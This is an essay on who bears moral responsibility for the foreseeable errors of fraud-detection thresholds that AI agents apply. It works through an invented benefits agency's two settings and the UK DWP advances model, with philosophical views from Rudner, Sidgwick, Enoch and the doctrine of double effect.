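# Moral responsibility for the foreseeable errors of policies that AI agents carry out

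## How a threshold fixes an error rate, and what responsibility for errors can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on cases by itself, under instructions and limits that people set. When an organisation uses such agents to make many similar decisions, the people in charge can usually test the system on past cases with known answers and estimate how many decisions it will get wrong, but not which ones. They choose how the system will run, roughly the expected number of errors occur, and each error affects someone. Moral philosophers, theorists of risk and scholars of tort (the law of compensation for accidents and other wrongs) disagree about what the people in charge are responsible for. Most of the arguments are older than AI and come from discussions of wartime bombing, medicine and road accidents.

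### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A typical system works in two steps. It first gives each case a score. For a benefit claim, the score is an estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent, based on patterns in past claims. The system then acts on the case if the score is at or above a chosen value, the threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*). The score is based on evidence, but somebody has to choose the threshold. The policy-setter is the person or body that chooses it and lets the system run on it. British police choose such a threshold when they search a database of faces, and a pilot in Utah that lets an AI system renew prescriptions raises the same issue.

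Since 2021, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to score requests for advances, which people new to Universal Credit can ask for before their first regular payment. The public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, lists the output as a probability that the request is fraudulent. According to Counsel, a magazine for barristers, staff review requests that score above a threshold. The department paid 1.4 million advances in the year to March 2025. Its fairness assessment of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), describes the two extremes it had to choose between. It could check nobody, which it ruled out, or demand evidence from every claimant before paying, which would delay all the honest ones. Honest claimants whom the model flags wait a median of one day longer for the money. Staff make every decision, without seeing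 the score. Even so, Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, found the tool still controversial after five years.

The next example involves no member of staff. An invented agency has AI agents that review 1,000,000 benefit claims a year and stop payment on the ones they judge fraudulent. Of these claims, 20,000 are fraudulent and 980,000 are honest. A false positive is a case the system acts on when it should not, here an honest claim on which the agents stop payment. A false negative is a case the system leaves alone when it should act, here a fraudulent claim that the agency pays. The policy-setter can choose between two thresholds. Setting A is lower, so the agents act on weaker suspicion, and Setting B is higher.

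| | Setting A | Setting B | Moving from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 16,000 | 12,000 | 4,000 more |
| Frauds paid (false negatives) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 fewer |
| Honest claimants stopped (false positives) | 9,800 | 1,960 | 7,840 more |
| All payments stopped | 25,800 | 13,960 | 11,840 more |
| An honest claimant's risk of a stop | 1% | 0.2% | five times as high |
| Honest people as a share of those stopped | 38% | 14% | 24 points higher |

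Changing the threshold cannot reduce both kinds of error at once, because the scores of honest and fraudulent claims overlap. Fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances, as DWP points out, so a fraudulent request can look much like a legitimate one. Lowering the threshold selects more of both. A better scoring system could separate the two groups more clearly and reduce both errors, but that requires new data or a new model, and the policy-setter has to choose a threshold for the existing system.

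The two percentages in the last rows of the table describe the same 9,800 people. Under Setting A, the agents treat 99% of honest claimants correctly, yet nearly two in five of the people they stop have done nothing wrong. This happens because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a 1% error rate among honest claimants produces a group comparable in size to the fraudulent one.

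Under A, the agents stop everyone they would stop under B and make 11,840 more stops. Of these additional stops, 4,000 catch frauds, about one in three. So the policy-setter is deciding whether the agents should also stop claims in a band of middling scores, where their stops would be mistaken about twice as often as correct.

If claims kept arriving in the same mix and errors were independent, the policy-setter could predict the yearly count of false positives under A to within about 200 in nineteen years out of twenty. A real agency's predictions would be less precise because the mix of claims changes over time. The 1% is also an average, and some honest people run a much higher risk because their circumstances resemble those in past frauds. DWP found that its model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, while staff turned down flagged requests at an equivalent rate in both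 groups. This implies that honest non-UK applicants were more likely to be flagged than honest UK applicants.

### Why no threshold is free of values

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He started from two premises that most scientists would grant: scientists accept and reject hypotheses, and no evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be "will depend on how serious a mistake would be", where "serious" has its ordinary moral sense. People want much more confirmation that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound, because a defective buckle would not kill anyone.

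Some empiricists objected that a scientist's job is only to work out and report how probable the hypothesis is, and that society decides whether the probability is high enough to act on. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of *p* amounts to accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis. This is probably the least secure step in the paper, since a critic can say that a scientist may state an estimate without accepting it in the full sense the argument needs. But the empiricists' objection does not excuse the policy-setter. A system that only reported probabilities would stop no payments. Someone has to decide how high the probability must be to stop a payment, and the objectors themselves left that kind of decision to society. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*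 (2026) treats the wider point, that coherent social planning under uncertainty takes both knowledge and values, as settled among philosophers.

A scoring system lets one write the judgment as a number. Let *c* be the harm of stopping one honest claimant and 1 − *c* the harm of paying one fraud, scaled so that the two add up to one. If a claim has probability *p* of being fraudulent, the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*c* from stopping it and *p*(1 − *c*) from paying it. Stopping does less expected harm exactly when *p* is greater than *c*. A model is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of fraud, so that, for example, about 30% of the claims that score 0.3 are fraudulent. For such a model the best threshold is equal to *c*, a result that Flores and colleagues state as a theorem.

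So whoever sets a threshold acts as if *c* had some value, whether or not anybody has thought about it. In the invented agency, Setting A is better than Setting B only if 7,840 extra wrongful stops do less harm than catching 4,000 extra frauds does good, which requires *c* to be below about 0.34. A policy-setter who prefers A must therefore hold that paying one fraud is at least 1.96 times as bad as cutting off one honest claimant. The claims data can't settle whether that is true. It depends on how much money each fraud takes, how long an honest household goes without payment, how that affects the household, and how one weighs public money against private hardship.

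A policy-setter who picks the more accurate setting still answers the moral question, because accuracy counts every error the same and so fixes *c* at one half. That setting is B, which gets 99.0% of claims right against 98.6% for A. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that the two kinds of error are exactly equally bad. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where a court that maximised accuracy would rate a wrongful imprisonment no worse than a wrongful release. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024, and found that at two of the three, more than half the papers used accuracy to judge this kind of system. Accuracy is an odd measure for the benefits agency in another way, since agents that never stopped a payment would score 98%.

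The supplier of a system may have already decided how much each kind of error matters before the policy-setter is involved. *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?* (Silk 2021) uses the philosopher Koray Karaca's distinction between two ways of training a model. Cost-insensitive training gives every error the same weight, while cost-sensitive training gives different errors different weights, which the modeller chooses. An agency that buys a finished system may therefore be applying the moral views of an engineer whom nobody there has met. Rudner worried about judgments that people make "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly", and thought that objectivity required bringing them into the open. A policy-setter who keeps the supplier's default has still accepted some trade-off between catching fraud and protecting honest claimants. Rudner's argument shows that such a judgment takes place,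 but his 1953 paper does not address whether the person who makes it is responsible for the 9,800 results.

### What the policy-setter intends, and whom the errors hit

The policy-setter who picks A expects 9,800 wrongful stops and wants none of them. Philosophers distinguish such foreseen harm from intended harm. An actor intends a harm when they seek it, as an end or as a means, and merely foresees it when they expect it from a choice without seeking it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the standard example of two bombers who will kill the same number of civilians. The terror bomber intends the deaths as a means of breaking the enemy's will. The tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and knows that civilians nearby will die, only foresees the deaths.

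By these definitions the wrongful stops are foreseen harm, since the agency would be glad if none of them happened. An agency that cut off honest people to frighten others out of claiming would intend the harm, even if its figures were identical. But classing a harm as foreseen doesn't settle who is responsible for it. The same encyclopedia entry warns that classing civilian deaths as side effects is not enough to absolve the bombers of moral responsibility for them.

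Victims can also be identified or statistical. An identified victim is a particular person whom the actor already knows to be facing the harm. A statistical victim is someone who will be harmed but whom no one can pick out when the actor makes the choice. The best-known examples come from a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. His identified victim is a six-year-old girl who needs an operation to live until Christmas, and strangers will send a flood of small donations to pay for it. His statistical victims are the few additional people who will die if hospitals get slightly worse without a sales tax, and hardly anyone will give money to prevent those deaths. Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces the phrase "value of statistical life" to this essay and credits Schelling with the move from valuing lives to valuing risks. Schelling hoped that this move would avoid the moral problem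 of pricing a life, but Banzhaf thinks it made the problem worse.

Someone with statistical knowledge knows that an activity will almost certainly harm somebody, but not whom, while someone with individualized knowledge knows that an act will very probably harm a particular person. The agency has only statistical knowledge when it chooses a threshold, but it can gain individualized knowledge during the year. If a claimant rings in March with her payslips, and a clerk sees that the agents made a mistake but leaves the stop in place, the agency is from then on harming a person it can name.

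### Four questions inside one word

Whether the policy-setter is "responsible" for the errors is a confusing question because the word can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) notes that it overlaps with accountability, liability, blameworthiness, the duties of a role and plain causation. Four questions matter for a threshold.

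One question is whether the agency, given what it knew, could permissibly run the system at that setting. It is about the policy and its alternatives, and answering it doesn't require examining anyone's character.

Blameworthiness is a matter of persons. To be blameworthy is to be a fit target of blame for a choice that was at fault.

Answerability means owing the people you have harmed an account of what you did and why, whether or not you were at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law, uses an example to separate answering from blame. You come home to find that I have driven into your parked car. You should not blame me yet, since I may have swerved to avoid a child, or my steering may have failed even though I maintained it well. But you can expect an explanation, and you can fairly criticise me if I shrug and walk off. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*,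 applies the idea to a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but on Kiener's view he still owes the parents an answer, even if he can truthfully tell them only that he took every care and it was not enough.

Finally, liability means being obliged to pay compensation or bear a sanction. The law sometimes imposes it without fault. Kiener notes that under strict liability, proof that one took proper care makes no difference.

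In practice, these questions can have different answers for the same policy. Suppose the agency picks Setting B after comparing several thresholds and publishing the figures. It runs a quick appeals desk, and without some control on fraud it would have to cut everyone's payments. The agents wrongly stop an honest woman's payments for three weeks, and she falls behind on her rent. On these facts the policy was plausibly permissible, and it is hard to see who is to blame for the error. The agency still owes her an explanation, and a letter telling her that the error rate is within the expected range would not be much of one. A legislature could decide that public funds should cover her arrears and the late fee, in which case the money would come from taxpayers who had never heard of the threshold.

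A change in the story can alter our judgement of the policy without altering our judgement of the official, or the reverse. If the official in charge chose B only because it was the default in the supplier's software, and never opened the test results, the policy is no worse than before, but the official was careless and deserves blame for how they made the choice. If instead the supplier faked the tests, and the setting labelled B really stops 9,800 honest people, the agency may well be wrong to run the policy, but the official who relied on the figures in good faith is blameless.

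### Responsible for what?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, with some control over it; must know, or be able to consider, its possible consequences; and must be free to choose otherwise. The policy-setter easily meets all three for the choice of threshold. It is less clear that the policy-setter meets them in the case of the woman who fell behind on her rent, having never seen her claim or known that she existed. According to the same entry, people who design automated decisions fix in advance how the decisions will go, and rarely see what happens to the individuals affected.

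The policy-setter might be responsible for any of three things. The smallest is the policy, a single act that is either defensible or not. A larger one is the number of errors, which would require the policy-setter to explain why there were 9,800 wrongful stops in a year when there could have been 1,960. The largest is each error, which would mean 9,800 separate wrongs or debts, each owed to a particular person. The invented case shows why the last two differ. Of the 9,800 people wrongly stopped under A, 1,960 would have lost their payments under B too, and can complain only that the agency ran the system at all. The other 7,840 lost theirs because the policy-setter preferred A. Once appeals have shown who was honest, the agency could even name these people, since their scores lie between the two thresholds.

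There are five competing views of responsibility for a policy's foreseeable errors. On the first, people who foresee the errors and set the policy anyway are responsible for each one, whether or not they wanted it. Those who hold the second view distinguish intended from foreseen harm, and regard the errors as side effects that a good enough purpose can justify if the agency keeps them as few as it reasonably can. On the third, which is close to the law of negligence, people are at fault only if they chose or ran the policy carelessly, so nobody is to blame for the mistakes of a careful policy. Philosophers who hold the fourth view ask whether the policy is acceptable to each person it may wrong, but disagree about whether to judge that ex ante, by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, or ex post, by the outcomes themselves. The fifth view starts from the number of people and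 machines between the choice and the harm. Some of its holders conclude that responsibility is divided among many, others that nobody has it, and others that people owe it without having been at fault.

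## The view that foreseeing the errors is enough to be responsible for each

Someone who picks Setting A knows that about 9,800 honest people will lose their payments. On the first view, choosing it with that knowledge is enough to make the policy-setter responsible for every one of those stops. The classic statement of this view is in *Methods of Ethics*, by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He thought that moralists of every school judge an act by the effects the person foresaw when choosing it, and he proposed to use the word "intention" for all the consequences that someone foresees as certain or probable. Most philosophers now use the word more narrowly, but Sidgwick's reasoning doesn't depend on his definition. He wrote that we can't escape responsibility for foreseen bad consequences "by the plea that we felt no desire for them", because in choosing what we want we also choose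 whatever we know will come with it.

A good motive doesn't change this. In Sidgwick's example, a man commits perjury to save the life of a parent or benefactor. People can recognise his motive as good and still judge his intention wrong. The agency's motive, to protect public money, is also decent, but it chose a setting that catches 16,000 frauds and stops 9,800 honest claimants.

### From the total to each person

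Sidgwick's principle covers consequences that are "certain or probable". Setting A will almost certainly stop thousands of honest people, but each of them runs a risk of only about 1%, so it isn't probable that any particular one will be stopped. The principle therefore makes the policy-setter responsible for the total, but it takes a further argument to make the policy-setter responsible for a particular harm, such as a woman falling behind on her rent because of one wrongful stop.

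The American law professor Lisa Heinzerling objected in *The Rights of Statistical People* (2000) that describing deaths in statistical terms makes it easy to assume that they happen to nobody real. The total of 9,800 likewise consists only of what happens to real claimants, so it would be odd to accept responsibility for the total and deny it for every stop it includes.

Heinzerling asked what could justify treating statistical victims differently from named ones. In the United States, the Department of Transportation valued each life that a new rule would save at $2.5 million, and the Environmental Protection Agency used $5.8 million. The analysts who helped to develop such figures insisted that the figures applied only to statistical lives. Heinzerling found no good reason for this restriction. She argued that a person's right not to be harmed shouldn't depend on whether anyone knows who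 will die, and that if the estimates are uncertain, analysts should adjust the probabilities and not the value of the victims.

Some analysts say they value small risks, not lives. Suppose that 1,000 people each face a one-in-1,000 chance of death and would each pay $5 to remove it. This method values one statistical life at $5,000. Heinzerling answers that risk and death are separate injuries, so anyone who counts only the risk leaves out the deaths. The agency could likewise describe Setting A as a 1% risk that it spreads over all honest claimants. That description would be fair in January, but by December it would leave out 9,800 people who had gone without their money.

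In 1982 somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and no one knew which buyers would swallow them. Heinzerling cites the public alarm as evidence that people care about victims they can't name, but the case also bears directly on responsibility. The poisoner had only statistical knowledge and exposed each buyer to a tiny risk, yet nobody would hold the poisoner responsible for the death toll but not for each death. The case shows that not knowing who the victims will be is no defence. It doesn't prove that foresight is enough without an aim to kill, because the poisoner presumably had that aim.

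Heinzerling's argument fits the benefits agency better than pollution in one respect, because appeals can show which claimants were honest, while people may never learn whose cancer a factory caused. It fits worse in another, because she was writing about death and the right to protection from physical harm. A few weeks without benefits can do real damage, but they are easier to weigh against other goods. Even for death, her later essay *Knowing Killing and Environmental Law* (2006) asked only that the moral commitment against knowing killing play a role in environmental decisions, not that it always override other considerations.

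### Enoch's case against the distinction for states

An agency might accept that its victims are real people and still say it never intended to harm them. In *Intending, Foreseeing, and the State*, the philosopher David Enoch (2007) argued that this defence is doubtful for anyone and especially weak for a state.

He begins by separating two things that philosophers may mean by the difference between intending and foreseeing. The first is a difference in the actor's state of mind. The second is a difference in causal structure, which depends on whether the harm is one of the steps that bring about the good result or only a by-product of them.

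Some well-known imaginary cases raise a problem for the causal version. In Trolley, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. That death is a by-product, since the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty. In Loop, the side track curves back to the main line, and the trolley would kill the five if it did not hit the one person first, so the death is a means of saving them. Many people think it permissible to turn the trolley in both cases, and find it hard to believe that an extra bit of track could make a permissible act forbidden.

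Enoch adds what he calls the appropriate-question test. If a difference between two options matters morally, a person choosing between them should be able to ask about it without seeming to miss the point. Suppose an official hears that Setting A will cut off 9,800 honest claimants, and asks whether cutting them off will be part of how the setting saves money or merely a by-product. A conscientious person wouldn't need an answer to that question. Enoch is less sure that the test works against the version about states of mind, since it is unclear what people would be asking about their own future intentions, and the answer might change those intentions.

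Against that version, Enoch uses an objection from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who denied that people find out whether they may do something by examining their own intentions. William FitzPatrick has defended the distinction between intending and foreseeing by arguing that what matters is whether someone could do the act with acceptable intentions, whatever the actor's real ones. Enoch replies that FitzPatrick then has to explain why people can do some acts with acceptable intentions and not others. Enoch sees no explanation except the causal structure, in which case the distinction no longer depends on the actor's state of mind.

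These arguments reflect a more general charge, which Enoch shares with Sidgwick, that sorting the foreseen consequences of one's choice into intended and unintended ones looks like a way of evading responsibility for the unintended ones. Enoch notes that under criminal law, someone who fires into a crowd only to enjoy the sound of the shot, almost certain that people will die, can be guilty of murder. It would be absurd for the shooter to plead that he didn't want anyone to die. But the shooter has no good reason for firing, while the agency has a good reason to look for fraud. The case therefore supports the claim that the shooter is responsible for the unwanted deaths, but it is little help in deciding what a worthwhile purpose might justify.

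Enoch then gives two reasons why the distinction is weaker still for states.

The first is that a state's intentions come out of committees and procedures. At the meeting where the agency adopts Setting A, the finance director might want savings, the lawyer might want to satisfy the auditors, and one member might privately hope that a few wrongful stops will frighten people out of claiming, yet all of them vote for it. It would be hard to say what the agency intended, and it seems implausible that the 9,800 claimants' complaints depend on the answer. Enoch leaves open whether states have minds. If a mental state is anything that plays the right part in making decisions, a state with stable procedures may have some. If it requires experience, a state has none, since presumably "there is nothing it is like to be France". He also suspects that people often decide whether a state is responsible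 for something before they say that it intended it. If he is right, the supposed intention can't be evidence about the responsibility.

His other reason is that people who make policy must attend to every effect they foresee. He gives the example of a committee deciding whether to allow a drug. If its members set aside the patients whom the drug will harm because nobody wants to harm them, they fail at their task. The same is true of setting a threshold. The agency tested its system on old cases to learn how many honest people the system would stop, so it can't treat that number as outside the decision.

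Some legal theorists reply that a state's purposes do matter, because laws and policies express attitudes. On this view, an agency expresses contempt for honest people if it stops them to frighten others, but not if it stops the same number by mistake. Enoch examines the version by Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, for whom expressing an attitude through action means acting on the reasons the attitude gives. If that is all it means, he says, one can talk about reasons directly and leave expression out. This answer seems incomplete, because a public body shouldn't act on the reason "it will scare people", and criticising an agency for acting on it comes close to criticising what it intended.

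His conclusion leaves some room for that criticism, because he denies only that the distinction has *intrinsic* moral significance for states. An intention to harm could still matter as a sign of what will happen next. For example, an agency that wants honest people to be stopped has no reason to handle their appeals quickly.

Enoch also hesitates to discard the distinction altogether, which he says would be a moral revolution. Most people think it permissible to turn a trolley onto one person to save five, but monstrous for a surgeon to kill one patient and give the organs to five others, and the distinction is one of the few explanations offered for the difference. He thinks its appeal depends mainly on such judgements about cases and very little on argument. But he admits that he has not dealt with every version of it, or with attempts to defend its practical results on other grounds.

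### Companies and single officials

Enoch offers his two special reasons only for state action, and many of those who set policies aren't states. Both reasons seem to weaken as a decision comes closer to being one person's, though at different rates.

Suppose an insurer uses the same AI agents to stop payments on suspicious claims. The board set a savings target, the supplier recommended a default, and a risk committee then proposed the threshold. The insurer's intention is as hard to find as the agency's. Enoch's point about policy-making applies less fully to the insurer, because a government owes some concern to everyone its policies affect, whereas most people accept that a company may give extra weight to its own business. Still, the insurer has to consider the harm it does to honest customers, and it can't ignore that harm just because it would have preferred not to cause any.

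When a single official sets the agency's threshold, there is only one person's intention to consider, and she may have wanted only to catch fraud. But she is still choosing for 980,000 honest people on behalf of a public body, and her job requires her to think about all of them. When a landlord has an AI agent screen forty applicants for a flat, the decision is private and close to personal. Neither of the special reasons then has much force, so the case against the landlord has to depend on the general claim that we are responsible for whatever we foresee.

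Elizabeth Anscombe attacked that claim in her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy", where she singled out Sidgwick for criticism. *The Ethical Relevance of the Intended/Foreseen Distinction According to Anscombe* finds several grounds for her defence of the distinction, including her account of virtue, her belief that some acts are bad in themselves, and the moral weight she gave to people's states of mind. The ground that matters most for a threshold is her belief that some prohibitions are absolute. A rule against ever harming the innocent can cover intended harm, because people can always refrain from aiming at it, but not all foreseen harm, because sometimes every option involves some. Settings A and B both stop honest people, and if the agency stops nobody, it pays all 20,000 frauds and honest claimants may lose out when the money runs short. So anyone who treats foreseen harm exactly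 like intended harm has to give up absolute prohibitions and weigh harms against each other. Anscombe thought this disastrous, though a utilitarian like Sidgwick could accept it.

### Railways, knives and justified harm

A common objection is that the view makes too many people responsible. A railway company knows that over the years some people will die on its crossings, and a knife-maker knows that a few of its knives will be used in stabbings. If foreseeing a harm is enough to be responsible for it, then the railway company, the knife-maker and everyone who builds a road seem to be wrongdoers.

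Defenders reply that someone can be responsible for a harm and still be justified in causing it. Oakley and Cocking, in *Consequentialism, Moral Responsibility, and the Intention/Foresight Distinction* (1994), quote the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke, who says that we often can't achieve something valuable without results that nobody wants. She finds it implausible that we are less responsible for the harm because we didn't want it or because it was an unavoidable consequence of something more important. On this view, the railway is responsible for the deaths on its crossings, but it is justified in running trains if they do enough good and it has taken reasonable precautions.

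The knife-maker can also answer that somebody else decides to stab. Enoch is unsure how much that matters. He tends to think it inappropriate to ask whether other people will cause the harm by doing wrong, especially when a state asks, though less inappropriate than asking about means and side effects. The benefits agency can't give this answer anyway, because no criminal comes between the threshold and the honest claimant. There are only AI agents, which stop payments at the score the policy-setter chose.

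For Helga Kuhse, whom Oakley and Cocking also quote, responsibility depends on whether someone "freely chooses to bring about a state of affairs" that includes the harm over one that doesn't. Her test covers all 9,800 stops under Setting A. Choosing Setting B would have avoided 7,840 of them, while avoiding the other 1,960 would have taken a still higher threshold, a better system or no automatic stops at all. These alternatives have different drawbacks, so the agency must justify the two groups of stops differently. For the 7,840, it must show that catching 4,000 more frauds was worth making those stops, and for the 1,960, that it needed a system with an error rate like B's.

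The reply about justification also limits how far the view extends into criminal law. Anthony Moffa, in *Environmens Rea*, builds on Heinzerling's 2006 essay and considers whether policymakers could be criminally culpable for environmental decisions. The argument starts from the premise that morality and law universally condemn knowingly killing other people, even when nobody knows who the victims are. "Universally" is too strong if it covers every predictable death, since tort law doesn't treat a railway as an intentional wrongdoer just because it can forecast accidents. And if a policy was justified, the prediction alone can't show that whoever adopted it committed a crime.

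Once defenders allow that someone can be both responsible and justified, they have to say what "responsible" adds. In another passage of the same book, which Oakley and Cocking quote, Sidgwick explains that calling a man responsible for a harmful act means that it is right to punish him for it, mainly to deter him and others from similar acts. But if Setting B is the best policy available, punishing the official who chose it would deter officials from choosing it. So defenders need a different meaning of "responsible" from Sidgwick's to reply to the railway objection.

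The most plausible reading of "responsible" here is "answerable". On this reading, the policy-setter owes each of the 9,800 an account of why the agency ran a system that stopped honest people, and must count each stop against the decision to run it. An agency that wrote to a claimant "the algorithm made an error" would be denying this. It would be suggesting that the stop had happened to them both, when the agency had expected thousands of such stops and decided to accept them.

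Answerability matters, but it is much weaker than the responsibility the view seemed to establish, because it implies neither blame nor liability. Someone who thinks only careless policy-setters deserve blame could agree that careful ones owe every victim an explanation.

### Equal responsibility without equal permission

Foresight may also settle less than its defenders hope. Oakley and Cocking argue that even if people are as responsible for the harm they foresee as for the harm they intend, it doesn't follow that causing one is morally the same as causing the other when the outcomes are the same. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, make this inference.

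Two hypothetical agencies each wrongly stop payments to 1,960 honest claimants. One makes mistakes while trying to catch fraud, and the other picks out honest people on purpose to scare the rest. Both knew how many honest people would lose their money, and both could have done otherwise, so on the first view each is fully responsible for its 1,960 stops. Responsibility in this sense concerns whose doing the harm was. Someone can therefore accept that both agencies are responsible and still think that, because their aims differ, only the one trying to catch fraud was permitted to act as it did.

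Many consequentialists reply that a bad intention counts against the person but doesn't make the act worse. On this view, the officials of the second agency would be worse people, but their policy would be just as good as the first agency's. Oakley and Cocking think this untenable because it completely separates judging people from judging what they do. They may be right that the two can't be completely separated. But the judgements sometimes differ, as with the careless official who accepted the supplier's default and happened to get a reasonable setting, so the link they defend must be fairly loose.

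They do not defend the doctrine of double effect, the traditional set of conditions under which someone may cause harm as a side effect, which they consider an inadequate statement of what matters about the distinction. Their argument removes one common reason for rejecting the distinction, but they leave it to others to show why the distinction matters.

The argument also weakens the charge of evasion. An official who says "I never meant those people to lose their money, so it has nothing to do with me" is evading responsibility, as Sidgwick and Enoch complain. But suppose she says that all 9,800 stops are her responsibility, that she will explain herself to every claimant who asks, and that she was permitted to choose Setting A partly because the stops were side effects of a fair attempt to catch fraud. She is not evading responsibility, so to show that she is mistaken, Enoch has to rely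 on his other arguments, mainly that an agency has no clear intentions for her to appeal to, and that a policy-maker has to give every foreseen stop its full weight, whether or not anyone wanted it.

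## The view that the errors are side effects and not intended harms

An official relies on the doctrine of double effect if she says she was permitted to choose Setting A because the wrongful stops were only side effects. The doctrine holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing something good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this idea to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

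Philosophers differ on what the doctrine of double effect covers. Luban's *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (2011) describes the doctrine in its most general form as freeing people, partly or wholly, from blame for the unintended bad effects of permissible acts. The encyclopedia presents it more narrowly, as a principle about what people may do, which leaves open what they owe to those they harm.

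### Four conditions and Setting A

The theologian Joseph Mangan gave a standard statement of the doctrine of double effect in 1949, with four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself. The person must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means of producing the good one. There must be a serious enough reason for allowing the bad effect.

Checking claims and stopping suspicious ones is an ordinary part of running a benefits system, so the act is at least morally neutral. The agency intends only to stop fraud, and the wrongful stops don't help it catch anyone. If the 9,800 honest people had never applied, the agents would still have caught the same 16,000 frauds. By contrast, the terror bomber's plan fails if the civilians have left town before the raid.

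It is harder to say whether the agency has a serious enough reason for choosing Setting A, because the answer depends on the alternative. Compared with stopping nobody, Setting A prevents 16,000 frauds but causes 9,800 wrongful stops, which is worthwhile as long as a wrongful stop is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a paid fraud. Compared with Setting B, it is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop is at most about half as bad as a paid fraud. Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad would therefore prefer Setting B to Setting A, and Setting A to stopping nobody.

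Mangan's wording does not settle the comparison. The version in the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that a person who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. But Setting B gives the agency only three quarters of the good effect, with a fifth of the harm, so a defender of Setting A could reply that B does not achieve the same good.

Some critics, including the philosopher Alison McIntyre, object that the fourth condition is vague and that the justification depends entirely on whatever principle is used to decide whether it is met. The benefits case largely supports this objection. Settings A and B both pass the other three conditions, and so would a setting that stopped 100,000 honest claimants. The doctrine rules out some reasons for stopping honest claimants, but it can't help anyone choose a threshold without a separate account of how to weigh the errors.

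### Walzer's further demand

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that merely not intending civilian deaths is too easy a standard for soldiers. They must also try to reduce those deaths, and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. In one of his examples, from a British soldier's memoir of the First World War, soldiers clearing cellars with grenades shouted down first in case there were civilians inside, although the shout would also warn any Germans hiding there. In another, Free French pilots bombed targets in occupied France from a low altitude, which made their bombing more accurate but their flights more dangerous.

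How much risk soldiers must accept is still disputed. Luban recounts that Walzer and Avishai Margalit returned to the subject in 2009, debating Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, who had defended giving a state's own soldiers priority over civilians outside its control. Luban accepts a version of Walzer's conclusion, for somewhat different reasons. Even if Kasher and Yadlin are right, the benefits agency can't use their argument, because the agency exists to pay honest claimants.

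Most obviously, the agency could reduce the harm by moving to Setting B and accepting that it would miss 4,000 more frauds. But it could also have staff check the 11,840 claims that score between the two thresholds before stopping any of those payments. At an hour each, this would take seven or eight people a year. Suppose they did it rather badly, letting through a quarter of the frauds in this group and wrongly stopping a tenth of the honest claimants. The agency would then catch 15,000 frauds in all and wrongly stop 2,744 people. Compared with Setting A, it would miss 1,000 more frauds and spare 7,056 honest claimants. An agency that handles a million claims a year and won't pay for eight more staff could hardly say it had tried to keep the harm down.

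The agency could also warn people before stopping their payments. The Red Cross's rules of customary humanitarian law, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, require armies to take all feasible precautions and, when circumstances permit, to give civilians effective advance warning of attacks that may affect them. A letter asking for payslips a week before payments stop would let many honest claimants clear themselves. Some fraudsters would collect an extra week's money, but Walzer's principle implies that the agency should accept some of that loss.

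The comparison with soldiers is imperfect because Walzer's soldiers risk their own lives, while the officials risk nothing and the money for extra checks comes from taxpayers or other claimants. So there must be some limit to what the agency should spend on reducing its errors, but Walzer gives no formula for finding it.

### When an error stops being a side effect

Suppose two agencies run Setting A on the same software. One measures success by the number of frauds it catches, and corrects the figure when people win appeals. The other measures success by the money it hasn't paid out. If each stop saves £1,000, the second agency reports savings of £25.8 million, of which £9.8 million was owed to honest claimants. If it had moved up from Setting B, its reported savings would have grown by £11.84 million, about two thirds of it from honest claimants.

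Wrongly stopping honest claimants' payments does nothing for the aims of an agency that measures its success by the number of frauds it catches. But if an agency measures success by the money it saves, the wrongful stops help it meet its target. They are then a means rather than a side effect, even if nobody there bears honest claimants any ill will.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention suggests a way to tell the two apart. Someone who intends a result looks for ways to achieve it, tracks whether it is happening, and adjusts if it isn't. Suppose a better appeals desk halves the number of wrongful stops. The agency that counts frauds would be pleased. The other would see its savings fall by £4.9 million, and a manager under pressure might make up the loss by lengthening the appeal form or lowering the threshold. So an outsider could learn a good deal about an agency's intentions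 by watching how it responds when its errors fall.

Some cases fall in between. An agency might adopt a savings target before anyone has worked out how much of the money was due to honest people. The wrongful stops are then probably still side effects, though of a careless choice. If an auditor later reports the £9.8 million and the agency keeps the target, it is much harder to call the stops side effects.

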